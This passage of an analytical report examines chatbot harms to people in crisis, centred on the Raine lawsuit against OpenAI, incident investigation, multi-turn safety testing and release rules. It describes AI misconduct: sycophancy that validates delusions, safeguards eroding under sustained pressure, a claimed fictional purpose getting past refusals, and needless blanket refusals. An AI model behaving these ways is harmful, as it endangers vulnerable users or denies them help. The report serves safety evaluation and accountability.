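Experiments also provide evidence of benefit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews research in which talking to an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a six-week study, students assigned a wellness-focused companion app reported better emotional and general well-being than students without it. Another study found that texting a human peer daily reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

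Some users believe that a chatbot saved their lives. In a study published in 2024, Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. These reports have the same weakness as users' reports of harm, because nobody knows what would have happened without the chatbot. If a lab dismisses reports of harm as anecdotes, it can't rely on reports of benefit in its marketing.

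For many lonely people, the alternative to a chatbot is an evening alone. The trials give some reason to think a chatbot is better than that in the short term, but much less reason to think so for months of heavy use or for people who are losing touch with reality.

### Proof for blame and proof for a fix

A court needs good evidence that a company's conduct contributed to a person's injury before it makes the company pay damages. An engineer deciding whether to change the product instead needs to know whether the failure really happened and could harm someone else. Coroners in England and Wales can likewise report a danger without finding that it caused the death.

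OpenAI's response to the Raine lawsuit shows that whether a safeguard needs fixing is a separate question from whether its weakness caused a death. The company said that some safeguards might not take effect in longer conversations and that it was working on the problem (Los Angeles Times, 2025). That admission was reason enough for a fix. OpenAI could repair the safeguards and still deny in court, without contradicting itself, that their weakness had caused Adam's death.

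Even a case graded "unlikely" can justify a change. If the person in crisis never used the information the chatbot gave them, the chatbot didn't cause the death, but it will probably give the same information to someone else. A lab may also decide that its chatbot probably contributed, yet find no single reply it should have handled differently. Causation then matters a great deal, because the lab can't choose a remedy until it has worked out whether the harm came from the amount of use, the companion-like manner or something else.

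### Would labs overreact?

A serious worry is that labs that don't wait for proof of causation may respond to every tragedy by refusing to discuss suicide at all. By OpenAI's figures, a blanket refusal would turn away more than a million people a week. OpenAI's account of Adam Raine's chats describes a boy who felt ignored by the people he had turned to. If the chatbot had ended the conversation, that might have felt like one more rejection.

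The trials offer some indirect support for this worry. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, one of the two voices was deliberately neutral and professional. Automated classifiers flagged about 13% of its messages for failing to offer support, compared with 8% for the more engaging voice. Heavy users of the neutral voice also socialised less and showed more problematic use than heavy users of text. In the British trial, 16% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. However, neither trial tested outright refusals or was designed to study people in crisis.

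Kirk and colleagues also found that people rated the colder versions as just as helpful and liked them more as the month went on, and that their emotional health was no worse. These findings suggest that labs need not fear every reduction in warmth. A chatbot can stop acting like a devoted friend and still talk to someone who is suffering. Delusions need similar care because flatly contradicting them is often ineffective, as Mehta and colleagues point out.

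The evidence a lab needs before making a fix should therefore depend on how much the fix would take away from other users. They lose little if the chatbot refuses to supply information about suicide methods or stops agreeing that someone's family is poisoning them, so one confirmed failure is enough to justify either change. Ending every conversation that mentions suicide would deprive many people of something they may need, and a lab should want strong evidence of benefit before doing it.

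Labs may still lean towards refusing too much, because harm from a refusal is harder to see than harm from a reply. A harmful reply stays in the log, where a family's lawyer can find it. A person whom the chatbot turns away may close the app, and if they come to harm, the log will contain little more than a refusal and a crisis line number. To find out how refusals affect people, a lab would have to follow up with willing users and ask whether they reached anyone else.

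## Finding out what failed in the product

Once a lab has decided that a failure needs fixing, it has to find out which part of the product failed. A training method, a stored memory, a classifier threshold or a hurried release may have caused the harmful reply. A lab that corrects only the reply will probably see the same failure again in different words.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a method for finding the causes of failures in AI systems that act on a user's behalf, and most of it applies to chatbots. The method draws on aviation, where investigators trace a pilot's mistake back through supervision to the airline's habits. It sorts causes into three groups: system factors (how the developer trained and set up the model), contextual factors (the inputs the model received in the incident) and cognitive errors (visible mistakes, such as overlooking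 a message, misreading it, or reading it correctly and choosing a bad response). The term "cognitive" does not imply that the model has a mind.

### Reconstructing an incident

Investigators have to secure the evidence quickly, because companies delete much of it on a schedule. Ezell and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which in 2025 stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. A family may need longer than 30 days just to get into a dead relative's phone. As soon as a lab hears of an incident, it should preserve:

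- every conversation on the account, including uploaded images and any replies that the user regenerated
- the exact model version behind each reply, with settings such as how much randomness the software allowed
- the hidden instructions and the contents of memory as they stood on each date, since both may have changed afterwards
- every classifier score, the threshold in force at the time, and whatever the score triggered
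- the log of changes to the model and the software around it
- the records of who approved those changes, which risks they had written down, and what escalation route existed.

The last item is easy to forget, but Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, argue that investigators need this organisational record as well as the technical one, because a procedural gap may have contributed to the incident. The lab should also keep a working copy of the model so that investigators can rerun the conversation. All this material is as private as a psychiatric file, so the lab should limit who can open it.

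The next step is to build a timeline with three columns: what the user wrote, what the product did, and what the company changed. Press accounts usually lack the third column. If someone's daily use doubled the week after a new memory feature arrived, the feature is worth examining closely, but a doubling the week before probably has another cause.

Investigators then mark each point in the timeline where a different response was possible, noting what that response would have been and which layer could have produced it. Hindsight can distort these judgments, because almost any gloomy remark looks like a warning to a reader who knows the outcome. A lab can reduce this bias by giving clinicians the conversation only up to the marked point, mixed in with similar conversations that ended well, and asking what they would have done.

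The lab can assign each failure to a layer by rerunning the conversation from the marked point and changing one thing at a time. Replies vary from run to run, so each version needs dozens of runs. If the original setup produces a harmful reply in 30 of 50 runs and clearing the memory reduces that to two, memory clearly contributed to the failure. If clearing it makes no difference, the lab can try removing the earlier messages and then changing the instructions. If none of these changes helps, the fault probably lies in training. Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which can suggest where to look, though Ezell and colleagues warn that this text does not always match the process that produced the answer. Reruns also can't show how the person would have reacted to a better reply.

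More than one layer is often at fault. Ezell and colleagues accept that a factor can belong to two of their groups, and advise analysts to choose whichever group points to a useful correction.

The last step is to look for the management decision behind each failure. Reviewers who find that the model was sycophantic, for example, should also examine the decisions to train it on users' approval and to release it. They should record what the people who made those decisions knew, which alternatives they rejected and why. Reviewers can stop when they reach a decision that someone in the company could make differently next time.

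### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024, according to his family's *First Amended Complaint*. By late autumn he was describing his anxiety to it, and in December he told it that he found the thought of suicide calming. He died on 11 April 2025. The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. The family alleges that Adam told ChatGPT about several suicide attempts, and that it gave him information about methods and advised him against opening up to his mother.

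OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and blames his misuse of it. *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager's suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot* (Davies, 2025) reports that the company also said Adam should not have used ChatGPT without parental consent or bypassed its protective measures. Four of the family's allegations concern how the product failed. OpenAI's response to them is hard to determine, partly because California generally lets a defendant deny a whole complaint in one sentence, so OpenAI's silence on a particular point is not an admission.

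**Growth in use.** The family's lawyers issued a press summary, *News Alert* (2025), with the amended complaint. According to the summary, Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to 200 in March and 300 in April, and the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 11% and then 17%. The complaint's own account of the facts includes a "tenfold increase" but not the percentages.

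These numbers are hard to reconcile with others in the same case. If 17% of 300 daily chats contained self-harm language, there would be about 51 such chats a day, or more than 350 a week. But according to the complaint, OpenAI's system was flagging just over 20 messages a week by April, and Adam mentioned suicide 213 times in all. The lawyers may have taken 300 from his busiest days, used a very broad definition of self-harm language, or included ChatGPT's replies, which allegedly mentioned suicide 1,275 times. The rise could easily be real under any of these explanations, but its size is uncertain. Davies reports no reply from OpenAI to the figures. The company has objected generally that the family quoted selected parts of the chats, but that objection is weaker against a count of the whole log.

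The *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and never stopped a conversation. It presents the scores as a real-time record. However, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reported the same total in August 2025, when the family had only just sued and could hardly have obtained internal logs through discovery. The lawyers may have run Adam's messages through the moderation tool that OpenAI offers to software developers. In that case the scores would still be important evidence of what OpenAI could have detected, but they wouldn't show that it flagged the messages at the time.

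Allegedly, the last photograph Adam uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk, yet ChatGPT's written reply acknowledged what he meant. If so, the model had detected a danger that the classifier missed, and the product had no way to turn that into an alert. Raising the classifier's accuracy would be one fix, but letting the model itself trigger the alert might be quicker.

Press accounts of OpenAI's answer report no specific reply about the flags. But three months earlier, OpenAI had conceded in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated how severe the content was.

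**Changes to the written rules.** OpenAI publishes a document on how its models should behave, called the Model Spec since 2024. The family alleges that the company weakened the rules on suicide twice. Under guidelines from July 2022, ChatGPT was to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". On 8 May 2024, five days before the release of GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced these guidelines with an instruction to let distressed users feel heard, offer crisis resources and not "change or quit the conversation". On 12 February 2025, it published a version that did not list self-harm as disallowed content but had a separate section with an instruction to take extra care in risky situations.

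The texts are public, so there is little doubt that the wording changed. What the changes meant is less clear:

- The family reads the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide. But the rule covered requests for harmful content, and someone who says they are in despair isn't obviously requesting any.
- The lawyers' summary describes the February change as downgrading the ban on encouraging self-harm. Ostrovsky (2025), in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*, found that the ban was still in the document, and the complaint acknowledges this too.
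- The complaint says OpenAI removed self-harm from the disallowed list. Ostrovsky describes the list as new in February, in which case there was nothing to remove.
- OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy. If that is right, the May 2024 text may have described what ChatGPT was already doing.

Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told Ostrovsky that an instruction to keep talking contradicts an instruction not to enable self-harm. It is possible in principle to follow both, as a good crisis counsellor does. But doing so requires a new judgment before each reply, which a flat refusal does not, and a model's judgment may get worse as a conversation goes on.

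OpenAI did not respond to Ostrovsky. eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death* reports that the company declined to comment on the specifics and said it continuously refines its systems. Edelson told NBC News that OpenAI had ignored both rule changes in its answer, though he is not neutral.

**Shortened testing.** The family alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety tests into one week to release GPT-4o a day before a Google event, and that Sam Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. The complaint relies on press reports for the claim that testing took one week. It also quotes OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, calling the process "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". Edelson says OpenAI's answer also ignored this allegation, and the press accounts include no specific denial.

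Even if the allegation is true, more testing time might not have helped. The complaint cites results that OpenAI published in August 2025 with its next major model, GPT-5. GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions in tests of single questions, but 73.5% in tests of whole dialogues. The dialogues may also have contained harder requests, so conversation length may not explain the whole gap. But a team that asked only single questions could have tested for months and still seen a perfect score. OpenAI also updated GPT-4o during the eleven months between its release and Adam's death, so an investigator would have to establish whether the version he used still had the original weakness.

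OpenAI's own records could settle most of this:

| Allegation | Layer | Records to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Use and self-harm content rose steeply | Model and memory | Daily counts from the full log, under one definition, including February |
| Flags led to no intervention | Classifiers and reviewers | Scores stored at the time, thresholds, and what each flag triggered |
| OpenAI loosened the written rules | Training and instructions | Drafts and approvals, and the dates when models trained on each version went live |
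| OpenAI cut testing short | Management | The test plan, the results and the release approval |

The February count matters because the family links Adam's growing use to the rule change on the 12th. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes intended behaviour, which the company then trains its models to follow, so a new version doesn't affect users until they get a model trained on it. If Adam's use was already rising steeply in early February, or if the model did not change until later, the rule change can't explain why his use began to rise.

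### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It wrote that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentioned suicide, but might give an answer that went against its safeguards after many messages. It said that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as the exchange grows.

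The likely mechanism is that developers do much of their safety training on short exchanges, but after hundreds of messages the model's input also includes the user's framing, an intimate tone and any earlier concessions, all of which make another concession more likely.

Salmani and Lewis tested this in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (September 2026), using three models whose weights anyone can download. They gave each model a harmful request, either for specialised medical advice or for information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pressing for an answer, and an automated judge labelled every reply safe or unsafe. For short conversations, the researchers had both sides produce two alternatives at every turn and followed all the branches. For long ones, they ran 2,500 separate conversations of 51 replies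 for each model and request.

| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

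Most of the loss came within the first six replies, so most of it did not require a long session. The simulated user's messages tended to become milder later, while the model's replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the accumulated history caused some of the decline, although a mildly worded message can still pursue a harmful aim.

The study is good evidence that a strong first reply predicts little about the fiftieth, but it is weaker evidence about people in distress. The simulated user was an adversary who never gave up, so the results don't separate the effects of conversation length and pressure. The models were also much smaller than those behind ChatGPT, and a single automated judge graded everything.

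OpenAI's later figures suggest that the problem outlasted GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that an update had improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, which means the earlier rate was at most 67%. OpenAI had designed those tests to be difficult, so ordinary conversations presumably went better. But seven months earlier, according to The Decoder, OpenAI had described its model as more than 95% reliable in long, challenging conversations. The difference shows that such figures depend heavily on which conversations the tester chooses.

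The Raine family calls this explanation a distraction. They say that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in the first exchange of a chat. If investigators confirm that in the log, the length of the chats alone can't account for the failure, and they should look harder at the training and the written rules.

### Sycophancy learned from approval

To train a chatbot on people's ratings, developers commonly build a second model that predicts the ratings, then adjust the chatbot to score well with it. This can make the chatbot sycophantic without anyone intending it, even when each step looks like an improvement. Ezell and colleagues recount that OpenAI reviewed its sycophantic update of April 2025 and concluded that several changes, each of which had seemed beneficial, may together have caused the problem.

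This type of failure is better supported than most because OpenAI has admitted it, writing that GPT-4o had in rare instances fallen short "in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March 2025 from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Those emails came before the April update, so withdrawing it probably did not remove the whole problem.

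### Memory that carries a delusion forward

Memory carries material from earlier chats into new ones, so a belief that the chatbot endorsed last week can return as background information. The model has no independent way to detect that its own replies helped create that belief.

The evidence for this mechanism is still mostly indirect. Mehta and colleagues measured a chatbot's influence on its own later messages only within single conversations. A lab could test the effect across conversations by sending the same opening message to a deluded user's account with memory on and with memory off.

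Switching memory off for everyone might also make some users less safe. The Raines allege that ChatGPT's memory recorded that Adam was 16 and that he had called it his "primary lifeline", facts that should have made the product more careful. OpenAI now has a separate model write short, temporary "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, because a request that looks harmless on its own can be alarming in light of earlier chats. It reports a 39% improvement in safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases spread over several chats, which is reasonable evidence that ChatGPT had been missing such risks.

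### Accepting a fictional or research purpose

A novelist and a person in danger can ask the same question, and the model can only use their words to tell them apart. Accepting every stated purpose means a false one will work, but accepting none would make the model useless to novelists, nurses and researchers.

The best evidence that false explanations can get past safeguards comes from the inquest into Luca Cella Walker's death, where a detective testified that one had got past ChatGPT's. In the Raine case, both sides describe something similar but disagree about whose fault it was. OpenAI argues that Adam repeatedly disguised his intentions to get round the warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT suggested Adam might have a creative purpose before he claimed one.

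The log should show whether the user or the model first suggested saying the request was for a story. But OpenAI's defence already describes an engineering fault, because it implies that a 16-year-old could defeat the safeguard by misdescribing his purpose. It is more useful to establish what he had already told the model by then. A claim to be writing a story deserves some trust in a new conversation, but almost none from a user who has just described his own suicide attempt.

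### Detection without action

A product can identify a person in danger and then do nothing useful about it. The evidence for this is strong and goes beyond allegation, because OpenAI has described the relevant part of its design. In August 2025, it said that it sent conversations about harming other people to a small team of human reviewers, who could ban accounts and refer imminent threats to the police. It described no equivalent review for self-harm, and said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. If this account was complete, no human reviewer would have seen Adam's messages, however high they scored.

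That was a choice about what a flag should do, and there are serious arguments on both sides. Responding to the Raine case only by building a better classifier would still have been a mistake.

Automated detection also misses some failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were mainly technical faults, which are usually easier to detect than a user's slow decline. A lab should therefore be able to open an investigation based on a relative's report, even if no classifier flagged a problem.

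### Design for engagement

The Raines allege that OpenAI built GPT-4o to keep people talking. They point out that it often ended replies by offering to continue, and say that Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages in a day. OpenAI says its goal "isn't to hold people's attention" and that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks.

Some evidence supports the family. The Decoder reports that a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. The phrase is unsettling, but naming competitors for people's time doesn't establish that anyone trained the model to prolong conversations with suicidal users.

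Investigators can't settle the matter from the chat log either, because an invitation to keep talking would read the same whether it came from a company that wants more use or from clinicians who believe that a person in crisis should not be left alone. To tell the two apart, they would need to know which measurements OpenAI's managers looked at when choosing between versions of the model. If longer sessions or more frequent returns counted in a version's favour, the family's allegation would be largely right, whatever the company's stated goal.

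## Turning a failure into a test, a fix and a release rule

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes in detail how the company's managers chose wrongly between two versions of a model. It is the fullest public post-incident review that any lab has written about a chatbot's manner. The review concerns a sycophantic update to GPT-4o that OpenAI had released in April. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

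### The April 2025 review

OpenAI uses several scores, called reward signals, to steer a model's training. The April update added one based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before releasing it:

| Check | Result |
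|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Mostly about malicious users; none tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on use by experienced staff | Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| A trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying emotional reliance, but nobody had turned either concern into a release test. Managers therefore had to decide whether to hold the update back based only on testers' unease. They released it because trial users liked it, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call". The trial was also partly circular, because users' ratings had helped train the model and the trial counted similar ratings in the model's favour.

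The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That was quick, but millions of people could easily notice the excessive flattery. Two days of monitoring would be much less likely to catch a delusion that grows over several weeks in a few users.

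OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as possible grounds for blocking a release. It committed to blocking releases based on indirect measurements or testers' judgment, even when user trials looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates and their known limitations.

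The review is unusually candid about a bad decision, but it contains no test scores and doesn't identify who made the decision. The promised rule has no threshold, so an outsider can't tell which later releases it should have stopped.

### Writing the failure as a multi-turn test

To turn an incident into a test, engineers can start at the point in the transcript where investigators concluded the product should have responded differently. They should rewrite the conversation so that nobody could recognise the person, but keep the order of the user's disclosures and the chatbot's concessions. They also need variants in which the user is older or younger, writes in slang or another language, or reveals the danger earlier or later. Without variants, the lab may fix the response to one phrasing without fixing the underlying failure.

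The simplest multi-turn test is a replay, in which the model receives a fixed conversation and writes the next reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), a report on the models' safety tests, describes its replays as typically very long conversations seeded with earlier models' bad replies. A replay is easy to repeat exactly, but it measures whether a new model can recover from a conversation that has already gone wrong, even though that model might never have let it go wrong.

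A simulation can test that, because a second model plays the user and reacts to each reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes tests in which realistic but adversarial simulated users hold conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI grades every reply in these tests, whereas its standard tests grade only the last one.

Reporting only the share of replies that comply with a lab's policies can make a model look safer than it is. If 98% of replies comply and failures are independent, about 64% of 50-reply conversations will contain at least one failure. Real failures probably cluster, which would make the true share lower, but a lab should also report the share of conversations with at least one failure.

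Labs should test the finished product, with memory and classifiers switched on, as well as the model alone. OpenAI runs its standard tests of disallowed content on the model without the surrounding safeguards, which is a good way to find weaknesses in the model, but users get the whole product. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found large differences between how models behaved in the chat product and through the developer interface, where most automated testing happens.

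Versions of the same model can also differ. In November 2025, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88% on OpenAI's mental health test, while GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons for longer before answering, scored 68%. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because most usage happens there. If the gap between versions persists, testing this way could miss the version that handles mental health conversations worst.

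### Having clinicians grade the replies

Engineers can usually tell whether a reply contains dangerous information, but are less qualified to judge whether it would calm someone who is becoming manic. For its October 2025 update to GPT-5, OpenAI worked with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. Some wrote ideal replies, and others rated replies from different models. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies from the new model and earlier ones. OpenAI also ran automated tests with more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

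| Area | August 2025 version, automated score | October 2025 version, automated score | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The clinicians' results are less dramatic, though they aren't directly comparable with the automated tests, which used an earlier GPT-5 as the baseline instead of GPT-4o. But a 39% fall means the new model still gave about three undesired replies for every five from GPT-4o, which is hard to guess from a score of 92%.

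OpenAI built the newer tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Almost any different model would do somewhat better on such cases, even if it were no better overall. That effect is unlikely to explain a rise from 27% to 92%, and OpenAI also estimated that failures in this area fell by 65% in real traffic, so much of the improvement is probably real. A lab can be more confident of an improvement if it hides some test conversations from the engineers who train the fix.

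The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of replies and disagreed on roughly one in four. Their agreement rate is better than chance, since two people who each labelled half the replies "undesirable" at random would agree 50% of the time. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the figure, because without it a reader could easily mistake the difference between 95% and 97% for a clinical finding.

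Clinicians should almost all agree that a chatbot must not give information about suicide methods to someone who has just described a plan to die, but they may reasonably disagree about how firmly it should challenge a strange belief. A lab could require near-perfect results on cases where clinicians agree and use their average ratings for the rest.

### Fixing the model or restricting the product

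When the fault lies in the model, a lab can retrain it, but this takes time and may not work. Until retraining succeeds, the lab can change the model's hidden instructions, send risky conversations to a safer model, restrict who may use a feature, or withdraw the model.

OpenAI tried several of these with GPT-4o. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users protested that they had lost a friend or a creative partner. Within days, OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers. By October it was switching sensitive conversations to safer models. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. At ChatGPT's scale, that could be hundreds of thousands of people, and some of them described the loss as a bereavement.

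There was a good safety case for retiring GPT-4o. In OpenAI's own comparison, clinicians preferred the newer model, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic and reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o when tested in the chat product. The protests are weak evidence that GPT-4o was good for people, since we would expect users to become loyal to a sycophantic model, but they are better evidence that withdrawing such a model can hurt people. A lab that retires one should give plenty of notice, reduce access gradually, and check how the heaviest users are coping.

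On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. In the meantime, it limited their chats to two hours a day, lowered that limit as the deadline approached, and began introducing stronger age checks. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making stories with characters.

Banning open-ended chat for teenagers prevents many failures at once, including ones nobody has found yet, so it makes sense when a company can't show that a narrower fix works. But it also takes chat away from teenagers who were using the app harmlessly, and it protects only the people the age check catches. Adults are still exposed to whatever fault prompted the ban.

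### Checking for new faults

A fix can make a model worse at something else. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions on mental health and other measures. Scores rose in nearly every category of disallowed content, but on a test of factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%. Those losses are small, and most people would accept them for the safety gains.

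The most likely side effect of a safety fix is needless refusal, and OpenAI's main measure, "not_unsafe", can't detect it. It is the share of replies that don't break policy, so a model that refused every request would score 100%. A lab therefore needs a second set of test conversations in which caution would be a mistake, such as those with a novelist writing about a suicide, a nurse asking about an overdose, or a widow who says she can't imagine life without her husband. The new model should have to pass both sets.

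OpenAI has done part of this. When it introduced safety summaries in May 2026, it tested whether they made ordinary conversations worse and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. This is reassuring for everyday requests such as homework help and recipes, but overreaction is more likely in conversations that resemble a crisis. OpenAI also rated the summaries, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a summary could lead the chatbot to treat someone as dangerous over something they never said.

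### How many tests are enough

Suppose a lab runs 1,000 test conversations and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of such a clean result would be:

0.997^1,000 ≈ 5%

The lab can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%, but it can't rule out a rate just under that. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives roughly this upper limit.

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million weekly users, that is about 1.35 million people a week. If each has one relevant conversation, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean about 4,000 failures every week.

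| Conversations tested, with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Possible failures a week among 1.35 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 400 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | about 40 |

A failure here is a bad reply, and most bad replies will not lead to a death. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations are independent and resemble real ones. A lab learns much less from 1,000 light rewordings of one script than from 1,000 different conversations. But passing 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations suggests a lower failure rate in ordinary use.

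A lab can run 100,000 simulated conversations, but clinicians can't grade that many. A sensible compromise is to have software grade them all and have clinicians check every conversation it marks as a failure, along with a random sample of the rest. No practical number of tests can show that a chatbot with a billion users will never fail, so the lab still needs to monitor the product after release.

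Comparing two models also takes more conversations than people tend to expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, a lab needs about 2,300 conversations with each model. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5 Instant's decline on emotional reliance was "not statistically significant". That could mean the model was no worse or that the test was too small to detect a decline. A lab should publish the number of conversations and the range of plausible changes so readers can judge which is more likely.

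### Making the test a condition of release

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. When it ran the new tests on GPT-5.1 a couple of weeks later, GPT-5.1 Instant did worse than the model it was replacing. The share of failing replies rose from 5.6% to 11.7% on the mental health test and from 1.4% to 5.5% on emotional reliance.

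OpenAI called both changes slight regressions and released the model. Early measurements from a trial with real users pointed to a small improvement on mental health and a decline on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. OpenAI said it would keep investigating after the release.

There are reasonable arguments for that decision. The test conversations were unusually hard, the new model still did far better than the August version, and it scored slightly higher than its predecessor on self-harm. A rule that blocked a release over any decline could keep a worse model in use. But failures had doubled on one of the new tests and nearly quadrupled on the other, six months after OpenAI promised to treat such problems as possible reasons to block a release. OpenAI had not published a score that a model had to reach on these tests, so it could consider the results without being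 required to stop the release.

A proper release rule would specify:

- the passing score for each test, set before anyone sees the new model's results
- the largest decline from the current model that the lab will accept in each category
- the failures that block a release whatever the average score
- who may grant an exception, with written reasons and a date for testing again.

The lab should then keep the test for every later model, because a new training run can bring back an old fault. OpenAI still tests these areas, but by 2026 its models scored so well on some of the older tests that the results were no longer informative. This is one reason it moved to simulated conversations. OpenAI used those again for the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 and added its first tests designed for users under 18.

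Harder tests are welcome, but scores from a 2026 simulation and an October 2025 replay are comparable only if OpenAI runs both tests on the same model. A few conversations based on the original incidents should stay in the test set permanently, even if every model passes them.

### An outside test of companion apps and general chatbots

Outsiders can run many of these tests without a company's help. Liao, Lim and colleagues, from the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, compared companion apps with general chatbots in simulated suicidal crises (*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, 2026).

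They wrote six characters, from teenagers to an elderly widow, each in two versions. One version had suicidal thoughts but no plan, and the other was explicitly planning to die. A language model played each character in 20-turn conversations with the public versions of six products. Character.AI appeared three times, as a best friend, a therapist and a bully, which made eight setups. Each setup had 120 conversations, for a total of 960.

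Another model, GPT-5.4, checked each reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating harmful beliefs or discouraging human contact. One reply could receive several red flags. Companion apps averaged 15.1 red flags per conversation, compared with 5.0 for general chatbots.

| Product | Conversations with at least five red flags | Average red flags per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% | 15 |
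| Character.AI, bully | 86.7% | 17 |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% | 16 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 12 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 4 to 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 1 |

General chatbots differed widely, which their average doesn't show. Grok did about as badly as Replika, while the other three averaged about 2.7. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 are too close to rank confidently, since the gap between 10.0% and 16.7% is only eight conversations out of 120. Each also received at least one red flag in nearly half of its conversations.

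Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of its conversations but still behaved harmfully in most of them, so a test that measured only detection would have made it look fairly safe. In the explicit planning conversations, the share with at least five red flags fell from 23.3% to 10.0% for GPT-5.5 but rose from 65% to 100% for Grok. A lab that tested only vague distress, or only explicit plans, would miss these opposite changes.

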